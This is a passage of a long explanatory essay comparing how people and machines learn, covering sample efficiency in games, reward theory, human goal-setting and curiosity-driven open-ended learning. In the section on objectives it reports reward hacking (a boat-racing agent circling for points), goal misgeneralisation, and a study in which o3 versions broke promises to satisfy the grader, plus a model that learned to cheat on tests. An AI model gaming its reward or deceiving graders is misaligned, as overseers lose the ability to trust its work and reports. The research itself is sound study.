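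so finishing all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 0.005 = 0.005. EMPA's efficiency was between a tenth of the human figure and ten times that figure in 79 of the 90 games. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. In a game called Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person, whereas DDQN took 250,000 steps to solve two and never solved the others. When the researchers replaced EMPA's curiosity about objects with random exploration, it failed at many games.

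DDQN is a weak baseline here, because people usually finished within 1,000 actions, when such agents are still acting randomly. EMPA also had two large advantages, since it received a list of objects and positions instead of a picture, and its programs were written in a version of the language that defines the games. The study shows that strong prior knowledge combined with planning is enough for human-like speed in these games, but it doesn't show where a learner could get that knowledge.

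### How later agents caught up on Atari

Agents without such knowledge also began to learn much faster. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) describes the usual test, Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. Earlier agents typically had 500 times as much. EfficientZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to look ahead, was the first to pass the human median within two hours. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that its median score was 116% of the human one and that it beat the human player in 14 of the 26 games. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) presented an agent that does not plan ahead but still learned in two hours roughly what DQN had learned in 256. By then, no agent had reached the human level in all 26 games without far more play.

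The claim that reinforcement learning needs hundreds of hours to learn an Atari game is therefore out of date. But in a 2026 study, a newer version of EfficientZero took orders of magnitude more steps than people to learn other games like those EMPA plays.

### Priors from text

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also tested eight language models that write out their reasoning before they act. The models had no training on the games. At each step they received a text description of coloured objects and their positions, along with the full history of play, so all their learning was in-context. The researchers counted the steps each player took before first winning a level, then measured how far each system's distribution of step counts was from that of 32 people, with 0 meaning the two were identical. The distance was 0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, 0.49 for EMPA, 3.07 for DDQN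 and 3.22 for EfficientZero.

The language models had prior knowledge from text, much as the Frostbite players got some of theirs from the manual. They also had a general description of such games and some hints on how to discover rules, so they did not start entirely from scratch. People also had a higher success rate, solving 75% of their levels, while the best language model solved 65% and the worst 11%. After a first win, people usually found a shorter route, while several models repeated the winning moves exactly, including the detours.

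Prior knowledge helps less when a game contradicts it. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one, players earn promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. Players had five or ten attempts at each game. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's coding software, averaged 81.8 for its best attempts, and the "top human" averaged 84.3.

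Li and colleagues conclude that the best people still outperform agents, but they picked the highest scorer out of 21 to 30 students separately for each game, while the agent's figure is an average over three runs. The average student scored 43.6 and improved by 10 points between early and late attempts, compared with 27 for the agent. The students could not use code, which helped agents in some games. The best players explored more than agents did. The three best in each game repeated their earlier moves less, and after a setback they reached a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents.

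Without a record of earlier attempts, the same model did not improve at all. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) found that language agents' gains over repeated games were noisier and less durable than people's.

### How much reward a pretrained model needs

Pretraining also makes rewards more useful. An agent with random weights can't learn anything until it happens to earn a reward. If it picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, its chance of producing one particular five-token answer would be 1 in 10²⁵. A pretrained model that gets two out of eight attempts right has correct answers to reinforce from the first batch.

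A pretrained language model may need very few problems to improve through reinforcement learning. In 2025 Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a small mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family by having it attempt a single problem over and over. Its accuracy on a standard test rose from 36% to 73.6%, but all except about nine points of the gain came from putting answers in the expected format. The same year, Rulin Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards improved a larger Qwen model by about 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do. Other model families gained little from random rewards.

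These experiments show how little reward it can take to bring out an existing skill. Developers who want to extend a model's skills use much more. For the larger Olmo 3 model, everything after pretraining took only about a sixth of the training time, but in 2025 xAI described the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the scale of pretraining. The amount of reward needed varies with the purpose and depends heavily on how often the model already succeeds.

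### The era of experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of temporal-difference learning, think that experience should do most of the work. Their argument in Silver and Sutton (2025), *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, has three steps. Developers have used up most of the human data that can still improve the strongest models. Imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably not superhuman, because new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from what people have written. Agents therefore need data that gets better as they do, and only their own interaction with the world can supply it. As an example they cite DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning. (They also want most rewards to come from measurable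 effects in the world, which raises the separate question of who chooses them.)

The second step is strongest as a point about pure imitation. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing itself and beat the versions that had learned from human games. But Go has exact rules, so a computer can simulate it easily and perfectly. Developers of the leading language models also go beyond pure imitation by combining pretraining with rewards, so when such a model discovers something new, each side can credit the method it favors.

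The 2026 results so far favour combining pretraining with learning from experience. Agents that learned the block games from experience alone were far slower than models pretrained on a lot of text. *Game2Player* (2026) reports that training on gameplay roughly doubled the progress of two small pretrained models in one set of games, and also helped in a second set of games that weren't used in training. These results don't show which approach will eventually perform best, because a slower learner may end up ahead. Silver's new company could provide a cleaner test. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, it is scaling up reinforcement learning without pretraining or human data.

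Sutton goes further than the paper. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that imitation is not basic to animal learning. In his view, infants mostly try things out, and animals see examples of what happens but never of what they should do. Patel replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. He suggested that evolution produced reinforcement learners that imitate selectively, whereas AI developers start with an imitator and hope that rewards will turn it into an agent.

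Taken literally, Sutton's claim is too strong. People tripled their first Frostbite score after watching a video of less than a minute and a half. Young zebra finches memorise an adult's song, and those that grow up without hearing one sing abnormally. But the finch also supports part of the claim, because hearing the song does not tell it which muscles to move, so it practises for weeks until its own sounds match. In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues distorted what finches heard of their own singing, and found that dopamine neurons fired less after a distorted note and more when an expected distortion did not occur. The bird gets its target by listening and reaches it by trial and error, much as a child does with a motor skill she has watched. By contrast, a language model in pretraining gets the exact action to copy, the next token, at every step.

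## The predefined objective: rewards given to machines and goals people set

An Atari agent plays for points because its designers made the score its reward. A person playing Frostbite can lose interest in the score and try to visit every ice floe instead. Many people see this as the main reason why human and machine learning differ in kind. Their argument has two premises:

1. A machine learner optimises an objective that somebody fixed before learning began.
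2. A human learner does not.

Dupoux and colleagues argue that today's systems outsource their learning to human experts, because engineers write every loss and reward.

The argument is appealing partly because it treats objectives and goals as the same thing. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) defines a goal as a representation of a future state that an agent is motivated to bring about. A system could have one fixed objective and many changing goals, so evidence about its goals is not enough to determine its objective.

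### Can one number express any goal?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. On this hypothesis, machines that maximise reward are not limited to a special, narrow type of goal. Such a limit would make them differ from people no matter who chose the goals.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a reward can express a person's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. The preferences are between histories, which are complete records of what an agent observed and did, and between lotteries over histories.

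| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C |
| Independence | Anyone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B |
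| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step |

The first four come from the economic theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that every history h has a utility u(h), and that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. One could already define a reward as the amount by which each new step raises the utility, but this amount might depend on everything that had happened before. The fifth axiom rules that out. It makes the utility of a step t followed by a history h equal to

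$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

where the reward r(t) depends on that step alone. Computer scientists call such a reward Markov.

Some reasonable goals break these rules. For example, a judge may be unable to say whether justice is better than mercy, worse, or equally good, so her preferences are incomplete. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to give up goals with incomparable parts.

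Hard limits can also make a goal impossible to express exactly as a reward. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as it can while keeping the average risk of an accident at or below 1 in 1,000 per day. A fast schedule earns $500 a day at a risk of 2 in 1,000, and a slow one earns $300 at 1 in 1,000, so the company must choose the slow one. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the taxi stays in the garage, where it earns nothing and has no risk of an accident. The fast schedule then averages $250 a day at a risk of 1 in 1,000, and the slow one averages $150 at half that risk. Both schedules are now within the limit, so the company prefers the fast one. This reversal violates independence, so no reward can express the company's goal exactly. Engineers can instead assign a dollar penalty to each accident, but that changes the goal slightly.

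Psychologists have also shown that people's choices often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from behaving well in pursuit of it. This is a fair answer for an engineer specifying what a robot should do, but it helps less in a comparison with human learners, because nobody knows whether people who make incoherent choices have coherent goals.

### The car that must keep to one side

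Markov rewards cannot express some tasks, even simple and coherent ones. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who wants to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, by choosing his rewards.

Suppose Bob drives a car that alternates forever between a north road and a south road. On each road he can keep left or right. Alice does not mind which side he picks, as long as it is the same on both. She therefore wants "always left" and "always right" to be optimal and the two mixed policies to be worse.

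Let N<sub>L</sub> be the discounted total reward Bob gets on the north road by keeping left there, and define N<sub>R</sub>, S<sub>L</sub> and S<sub>R</sub> similarly. The values of the four policies are

$$V_{LL} = N_L + S_L, \quad V_{RR} = N_R + S_R, \quad V_{LR} = N_L + S_R, \quad V_{RL} = N_R + S_L$$

and it follows that

$$V_{LL} + V_{RR} = V_{LR} + V_{RL}$$

because both sides contain the same four terms. If "always left" and "always right" both reach the highest possible value, V\*, the left side is 2V\*. The mixed policies then also add up to 2V\*, and since neither can exceed V\*, both must equal it. Any reward that makes the two consistent policies optimal makes the dangerous ones optimal as well. Abel and colleagues prove the mirror image, in which Bob must take a different action in each of two states, and the same sum works there.

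The reward fails because it depends only on the present road and side, while Alice cares about how they relate to the previous ones. If the description of Bob's situation includes the side he last drove on, she can give him a reward of 1 for staying on it. Many human goals need this kind of memory. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) mentions Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of one supermarket's car park. Each space counted towards his goal only once, so a reward for parking in it has to depend on which spaces he had already used.

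To check whether such cases are rare, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial worlds, typically with four states and three actions. Under almost all the conditions they tried, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express, and such tasks were more common when the acceptable policies were less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them, so Alice needs to know where Bob will be driving before she chooses a reward.

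The lack of memory hardly matters for language models, because their situation includes the whole text so far. The remaining restrictions come mostly from incomparable values and hard limits. These are real, but they are a poor basis for distinguishing people from machines. Most of what people want can be written as a reward if the reward may depend on enough of the past. The reward hypothesis also doesn't specify who chooses the reward, or when.

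### Learned rewards and goals in prompts

Developers choose the objective in advance in both next-token prediction and ordinary reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states that reinforcement learning relies on the user to define the reward function.

It is harder to say whether the objective is predefined when a reward model learns from human comparisons. Nobody writes down what makes an answer good, and the developers may be unable to say. But they choose whom to ask, what to ask them and how to turn the replies into a score, normally before the language model trains on that score. Bowling and colleagues treat demonstrations, rankings and other interaction with a designer as different ways of passing on the designer's preferences, which seems right. The developers do not specify the content of the objective in advance, but they decide where it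 comes from, without input from the learner. When DeepSeek's model grades its own answers, the grades do influence its training, but the model grades within rubrics that other people approved.

Users give a model goals in prompts long after it has been trained. A user can ask it to find a bug and, five minutes later, to write a limerick about it. No developer had either request in mind, so these goals are not predefined. They resemble the tasks an employer gives an employee, who did not choose them either. The model may also set itself intermediate goals, such as reproducing the bug before trying to fix it. Its weights stay the same throughout, and it readily follows the request because of its earlier training on a fixed objective.

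The first premise therefore holds for the training objective but not for what a trained model does afterwards. The two can differ greatly in a language model but only slightly in an agent that learns one game from its score.

### The reply from evolution

A common objection to the second premise is that evolution gives people a predefined objective too. Hunger hurts and sugar tastes good before a person has chosen any goal. In this view, a child is a reinforcement learner designed by natural selection.

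Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a precise problem. Evolution "cares" only about fitness, the number of surviving offspring, but an animal learns from its own internal rewards. They define the optimal reward as the one that gives the learner the highest expected fitness:

$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here h is the life history of an agent that learns with reward r in a randomly chosen environment, and F(h) is the fitness it achieves. Fitness itself might seem to be the best reward.

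In the first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for every step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards that depended on hunger and thirst, and many produced fitter agents than any reward based on fitness alone. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. Every reward that beat the fitness-based ones penalised thirst in this way, and an extra penalty of about 0.04 for thirst worked best. If relief from thirst was too rewarding, the agent drank when it should have been eating.

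In the second experiment, food was hidden in two boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it as soon as a box began to open. In one version, there was no food during the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 rewards still made opening boxes more attractive to a hungry agent than doing anything else. Agents with this reward spent their "childhood" opening boxes for no benefit, and collected food at nearly full speed when it appeared. Agents with a fitness-based reward had to start learning about boxes then.

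Fitness is a poor learning signal here because it arrives late, and an agent with one short life doesn't have time to learn from scratch that water matters. The experiments used tiny worlds, and the researchers searched through the rewards exhaustively, which evolution cannot do. But *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes simulations in which agents inherit a reward from a parent and their survival depends on their own energy level, so rewards can evolve without anybody ranking the agents.

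These results strengthen the evolutionary reply by explaining how curiosity and play could be built-in rewards. They also change what the reply claims. Even if natural selection designed our rewards, we do not pursue fitness itself, as the use of contraception shows.

### Rewards that depend on the body's needs

What people find rewarding changes from hour to hour, which may look like evidence against a fixed objective. Homeostatic theories show that it need not be. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* defines a primary reward, such as food or water, by how far it brings the body back towards internal balance. Suppose the body has a setpoint, or desired level, for each need, and let d be the distance from the present state to all the setpoints together:

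$$d = \sqrt{(\text{water shortage})^2 + (\text{food shortage})^2}, \qquad \text{reward} = d_{\text{before}} - d_{\text{after}}$$

An animal that is short of 4 units of water and 3 of food is at a distance of 5 from its setpoints. One unit of water reduces this distance to about 4.24, a reward of 0.76, while one unit of food reduces it to about 4.47, a reward of 0.53. The animal should therefore drink first. Once it has reached the setpoints, any further drink takes it away from them, so the reward for drinking becomes negative even though the formula and the setpoints have not changed. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* derives this consequence for salt.

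This account works well for thirst, but Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, doubt that it can explain the rest of human motivation if evolution fixes all the setpoints. They start from what they call the reward paradox, which is that nothing in nature provides a score the way a video game does. The taste of an apple is just another sensation, and the brain has to work out its value. Evolved circuits may do this automatically for a hungry animal. But a committed vegetarian values a hamburger less, however hungry they are, and no gene specifies vegetarianism.

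They propose that people learn new setpoints, such as for financial security, moral worth or professional status, and find it rewarding to get closer to them. Once a pupil decides to become a lawyer, she can work out what will bring that goal nearer without comparing every possible future. That may mean studying tonight instead of seeing friends.

The direct evidence for this is thin. Juechems and Summerfield cite a finding that taxi drivers go home when they reach a daily target, even on busy days. In 2015, however, the economist Henry Farber analysed records of New York taxi trips and found that drivers mostly worked longer when they could earn more. In another study, people filled a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to how many they had of the scarcer animal. Their choices depended about equally on which animal they lacked and on how many of each were on offer.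 But the pay rule rewarded balance, and Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that converting both animals into money limits the conclusions. They also accept that people do some things because they like them, such as taking another bite of dessert when full.

### Goals that people make up

Better evidence comes from experiments that change a person's goal and keep the options the same. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value*, asked people to choose sometimes the best and sometimes the worst of several options. When the task was to find the worst, the least rewarding option fitted the task best. This fit explained people's choices and brain activity better than reward did, although brain scans also showed separate signals of expected reward.

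Goals can turn something meaningless into a reward. Molinaro and Collins review evidence that people learn immediately from outcomes they have never seen before if the outcomes indicate success at their current goal. These outcomes need not have been paired with food or money. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* classifies them as a third type of reward, alongside primary rewards, such as food, and secondary rewards, such as money, which people have learned to associate with primary ones. The dopamine system apparently responds to all three.

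People also stick to a goal after it stops being the best choice. In one experiment that Molinaro and Collins describe, participants had to reach either of two equally distant targets as fast as possible. When a seemingly random disruption put them closer to the target they had not chosen, they usually continued towards the original one. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, suggest that this is often useful because a stable goal protects people from distraction and keeps them going when rewards are far away.

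Molinaro and Collins argue that human interests are too varied for evolution to have supplied each one. There has not been time, for example, to evolve a taste for Sudoku. A defender of the evolutionary explanation could reply that evolution supplied something more general, perhaps a pleasure in making progress towards whatever goal one has. That may well be true, and Molinaro and Collins also think that the underlying machinery evolved. But this reply gives up most of the claim that evolution sets people's objectives, because an objective of the form "get closer to your current goal" leaves the person to supply the goal.

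Davidson and colleagues studied how people set goals. They gave each participant a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys, let them explore it, and asked them to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. Participants could play their game and revise it. The researchers kept 98 games and translated each by hand into a short program that takes a record of a player's actions and returns a score. In one game, for example, a player might earn a point for each ball thrown from the rug into the bin.

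The games relied heavily on common sense. People threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls. The games also reused parts. When the researchers counted the abstract components of the programs, such as "the player holds an object", they found 126 kinds. The five most common made up nearly half of all occurrences, while half of the kinds appeared only once.

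The team then built a program that invents games. It learned to score how human-like a game is by comparing the 98 real games with damaged copies, then changed and recombined games to find ones that scored highly. A hundred other people rated a selection of the games without knowing where each came from. They could not tell invented games from human ones when both were of the same general type. Invented games of types that no participant had thought of scored about 1.2 to 1.4 points lower for human-likeness on a five-point scale. The parts of these games made sense separately but often did not belong together. For example, one game combined throwing golf balls with an unrelated block-placing task.

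This is good evidence that people can produce workable new goals within minutes, and that a program can represent them. It is weaker evidence that people do so spontaneously, because the researchers paid them to invent something that could be scored and left out unclear games. Davidson and colleagues say they do not know how to write a goal like "I want to do well in school" as a program. The results also count against a sharp contrast between people and machines, because an invented game is a reward function once somebody has written it down. People and machines may differ in where their goals come from but not in the form the goals take.

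### When the objective misses the purpose

An objective fixed in advance can contain a mistake that the learner has no reason to correct. Designers usually specify a proxy, something measurable that usually goes with what they want, and the learner may find a way to raise the proxy without achieving the intended goal. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. It still scored about 20% more than human players. A person would see at once that this was not the point of a boat race, although people exploit proxies too, as when a school teaches to the test.

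The other danger arises even if the objective is right. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, and several different goals can lead to the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. In training the coin lay at the right-hand end of each level, and the agent learned to run to the right. It kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. The reward was correct, but the agent had learned a goal that merely coincided with it during training. Similarly, evolution selected for offspring and produced humans who like sugar and sex.

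A capable language model could acquire the goal of satisfying whatever is grading it, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a model with this goal behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. For the same reason, further training may not remove it.

The researchers separated the two by changing what a model believes. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other, these preferences are swapped. Putting this in the prompt would not have worked as well, because a model might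 disbelieve it or recognise a test. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

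The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on its estimate of the grader's preferences. On 14 sets of coding tasks, models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences as the run went on, on trivial choices such as quotation mark style. When the documents set users against developers, with no grader involved, the models' choices changed little over the run, so the models had not just become more suggestible. In a separate test of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original model and 86 for a version that had learned to cheat on tests.

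These figures are not for the version of o3 that OpenAI released, and the trend was much clearer on some tasks than on others. The method measures how far a model's behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader. It cannot show whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Still, the results are strong evidence that training on a fixed reward can produce a system that attends to the reward process and disregards the purpose of the reward.

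Researchers are beginning to work out why some traits spread in training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. In a simple simulation that used reward in place of offspring, traits became more common when they happened to accompany high-quality actions and rarer when they accompanied poor ones. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

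### Who decides what counts as success

Models take on goals that no developer foresaw, and training sometimes gives them goals that no developer wanted, so the argument is wrong if it means that machines pursue only what somebody specified in advance. It is also wrong if it means that people have no built-in objectives, because nobody chooses to find thirst unpleasant.

A narrower version of the distinction still holds, because people have some control over the goals that shape their learning. When a woman takes up the violin, she begins to treat wrong notes that meant nothing to her a year earlier as errors, and her playing changes because of them. Her choice of goal has changed what her brain treats as success. When a user gives a language model a new goal, the model works towards it for the session, but the objective used to adjust its weights does not change. The developers decide whether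 training ever takes that goal into account.

This difference comes from how people build machines today, and the mathematics of reward does not require it. A program could choose a goal, write a reward for it and train itself on that reward, and some experimental agents already do so within limits set by their designers. Developers of powerful systems have a reason to be careful about going further, because people can inspect a fixed objective and, if it is wrong, change it before the next round of training.

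## Open-ended learning: choosing what to learn next

In open-ended learning, there is no final task, and new goals and skills keep appearing. A learner that sets its own goals must decide which are worth pursuing. Children start doing this early. At an event described by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the psychologist Laura Schulz remarked that nobody has ever told a toddler to put clothespins on a cat, yet children do things like that every day. Engineers usually choose a machine's next task, but researchers have built systems that do some open-ended learning. In 2026, AI also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Both developments have made it harder to say what machines still lack.

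### Novel and learnable

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended if the things it produces stay both novel and learnable to an observer. These things, which they call artifacts, can be designs, scientific papers or ways of playing a game. The observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's loss in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t. The system is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is some later T′ with

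$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

so that something harder to predict always lies further ahead. It is learnable if seeing more of the past always helps:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)] \quad \text{whenever } t < t' < T$$

Their example is a student who follows another laboratory's papers. Suppose that after she has read ten papers, her loss would be 4 on the 20th and 6 on the 40th. The work is novel to her if this pattern continues, so that for every paper there is a later one that would surprise her more. If reading nine more papers reduces her loss on the 20th from 4 to 1, the work is also learnable.

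Random noise fails this test. Someone watching static on a television soon learns that any dot can be any shade. After that, no picture is harder to predict than another, so none seems new. A television that constantly switches to unrelated channels keeps surprising the viewer, but the earlier channels don't help her predict the next one.

A chess engine that has finished training is not open-ended either, because its policy is fixed. A grandmaster might learn from its games for years, but the games do not become steadily more surprising. An engine that is still training against itself is different. Hughes and colleagues argue that the successive versions of AlphaGo were open-ended for human experts, who found its moves improbable, learned from them and still lost to later versions. They would not be open-ended for an observer who already knew perfect play and so was never surprised, or for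 an average player, who would at some point stop being able to learn from them.

A child at play is a less clear case. Her parents may watch the same game many times in an afternoon, but over ten years she goes from dropping spoons to inventing board games, and the earlier games help her parents understand the later ones. This looks open-ended, but no one seems to have measured how well parents predict their children's games. Childhood also ends, but the definition allows a system to be open-ended up to some time limit.

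Science is the best example of open-ended learning. A student who knows Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but learning each theory helps her understand the next. Students can keep building on old results only because people compress them into textbooks. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is can no longer follow the chain rule, however many articles she has read.

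Open-endedness is different from generality. AlphaGo was open-ended but not general, since it could only play Go. Language models are general, but Hughes and colleagues judged in 2024 that they were not open-ended, because an observer who had modelled their fixed training data would eventually stop being surprised by their output. They made exceptions for models that developers retrain on new interactions and for models that work with an outside check on their output. Both practices have since become common, so the judgement applies much less to systems built around a model than to a frozen model on its own.

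Open-endedness also differs from creativity, because one brilliant theorem is creative even if nothing follows it. Long training doesn't guarantee open-endedness either. AdA, a DeepMind agent, learned in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, but its gains in new abilities began to level off after about a month. An open-ended system also need not be useful. Hughes and colleagues warn that one free to explore all of mathematics might end up pursuing obscure theorems.

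### Rewards for curiosity

Intrinsic motivation is a drive to explore or practise for its own sake. Engineers imitate it by having an agent compute its own reward, and the results depend heavily on the formula used.

Imagine an agent that can watch three screens and has looked at each one 100 times. The first shows static, the second always shows the same picture, and the third goes through 25 pictures in an order that the agent is beginning to work out. The agent's error is the share of its predictions that turn out wrong. A simple reward for novelty is 1/√n, where n is how often the agent has seen the present picture. A reward for prediction error is the error itself. A reward for learning progress is the amount by which the error has fallen:

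$$\text{LP} = \text{error before} - \text{error now}$$

| Screen | Error before | Error now | Novelty | Prediction error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Same picture (mastered) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Sequence (learnable) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

An agent rewarded for novelty or prediction error will end up watching the static and stay there, because every picture of static is new and the error never falls. Under the prediction-error reward, the sequence gave the higher reward at first, at 0.60, but that reward fell as the agent learned the sequence. An agent rewarded for learning progress chooses the sequence, and once it has learned it, the reward drops to zero and the agent can move on.

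Noise can still fool such an agent for a while. Suppose it estimates progress from its last 15 guesses, by comparing the first seven with the last eight. On a screen where it is right half the time by luck, the difference has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{7} + \frac{0.25}{8}} \approx 0.26$$

which is more than the real progress of 0.20 on the sequence. Good and bad luck cancel out over time, so the apparent progress averages zero, and a longer record makes it smaller. But the agent then takes longer to notice that it has really started to learn something.

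*Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) argues that the usual formula can be suboptimal and that the size of the change in error should count, whatever its direction. If the rules of a mastered activity change and the error jumps from 0.02 to 0.40, the usual formula gives −0.38, which drives the agent away just when it has something to learn. The absolute value gives 0.38 and draws it back. However, with absolute values, random changes no longer cancel out. With 15 guesses, pure noise would score about 0.21 on average, as much as the sequence does, so this version needs the longer record even more.

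### Whether people follow learning progress

The idea that learning progress drives curiosity comes from robotics, as *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) points out. It is one of several related theories, including an older one that people become curious when they notice a gap in their knowledge. People are often most curious when they are moderately uncertain. Learning progress would explain this, because people usually improve fastest at tasks of medium difficulty.

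*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on 382 adults. Participants guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked and immediately found out whether they were right. There were four families of monsters. In the first, the food depended on the only feature that varied. In the second, two features varied but only one mattered. In the third, the food depended on two features together. In the fourth, it was random, so nobody could learn to predict it. After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, participants chose which family to play in each of 250 more rounds. Everyone got a dollar regardless of how they did. The researchers asked 196 participants to learn as much as possible for a test, and told the other 186 only to play.

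The people who were trying to learn spent 37% of their time on the random family, more than on any other. Those who were just playing spent 23% on it and preferred the easiest family. Even so, 88 of the 196 people trying to learn mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 who were just playing.

Ten and colleagues then tried to predict each person's choices from two quantities, the share of recent guesses that were correct (PC) and the change in that share (LP):

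$$U = w_{PC} \cdot PC + w_{LP} \cdot LP$$

Here U is how attractive a family is, and the weights w differ from person to person. For more than 70% of participants in both groups, this formula predicted choices better than either quantity alone or random choice. Some people's choices depended mostly on their error rate and others' mostly on learning progress. Those drawn to learning progress spent less time on the impossible family, and 64% of them mastered the other three, compared with 35% of those drawn to high error rates.

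This is good evidence that many people take account of changes in their own performance, but weaker evidence that people generally seek learning progress, because the average weight on it was only slightly above zero and individual weights varied a lot. Many participants must have had a negative weight, meaning they tended to leave a family when their scores were changing. With only fifteen guesses, luck could also hide much of what was going on. The comparison between the two types of people is a correlation, so good learners may simply be better at noticing that they are improving.

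Novelty matters to people too. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 four-year-olds guessed where characters were hiding on a touchscreen. The children favoured characters that were newer to them and that they were learning more from, and children who were more interested in learning progress also learned better. In a separate study, Poli and colleagues found that people tended to stay where they were making progress, and that expected progress and novelty both influenced where they went next. No single formula from the table describes people well, and their attraction to novelty and difficulty probably leaves them open to some of the same traps as machines.

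### Agents that set their own goals

A curious agent can choose between screens without having goals of its own. Cédric Colas, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues study agents that set their own goals. They call these agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". Such an agent picks a goal g, tries to reach it with a policy that depends on the goal, π(a | s, g), and scores itself with a reward for that goal. In CURIOUS, a 2019 system, a simulated robot arm chose which type of goal to practise using the absolute value of its learning progress, so it also went back to practise things it had learned but was getting worse at.

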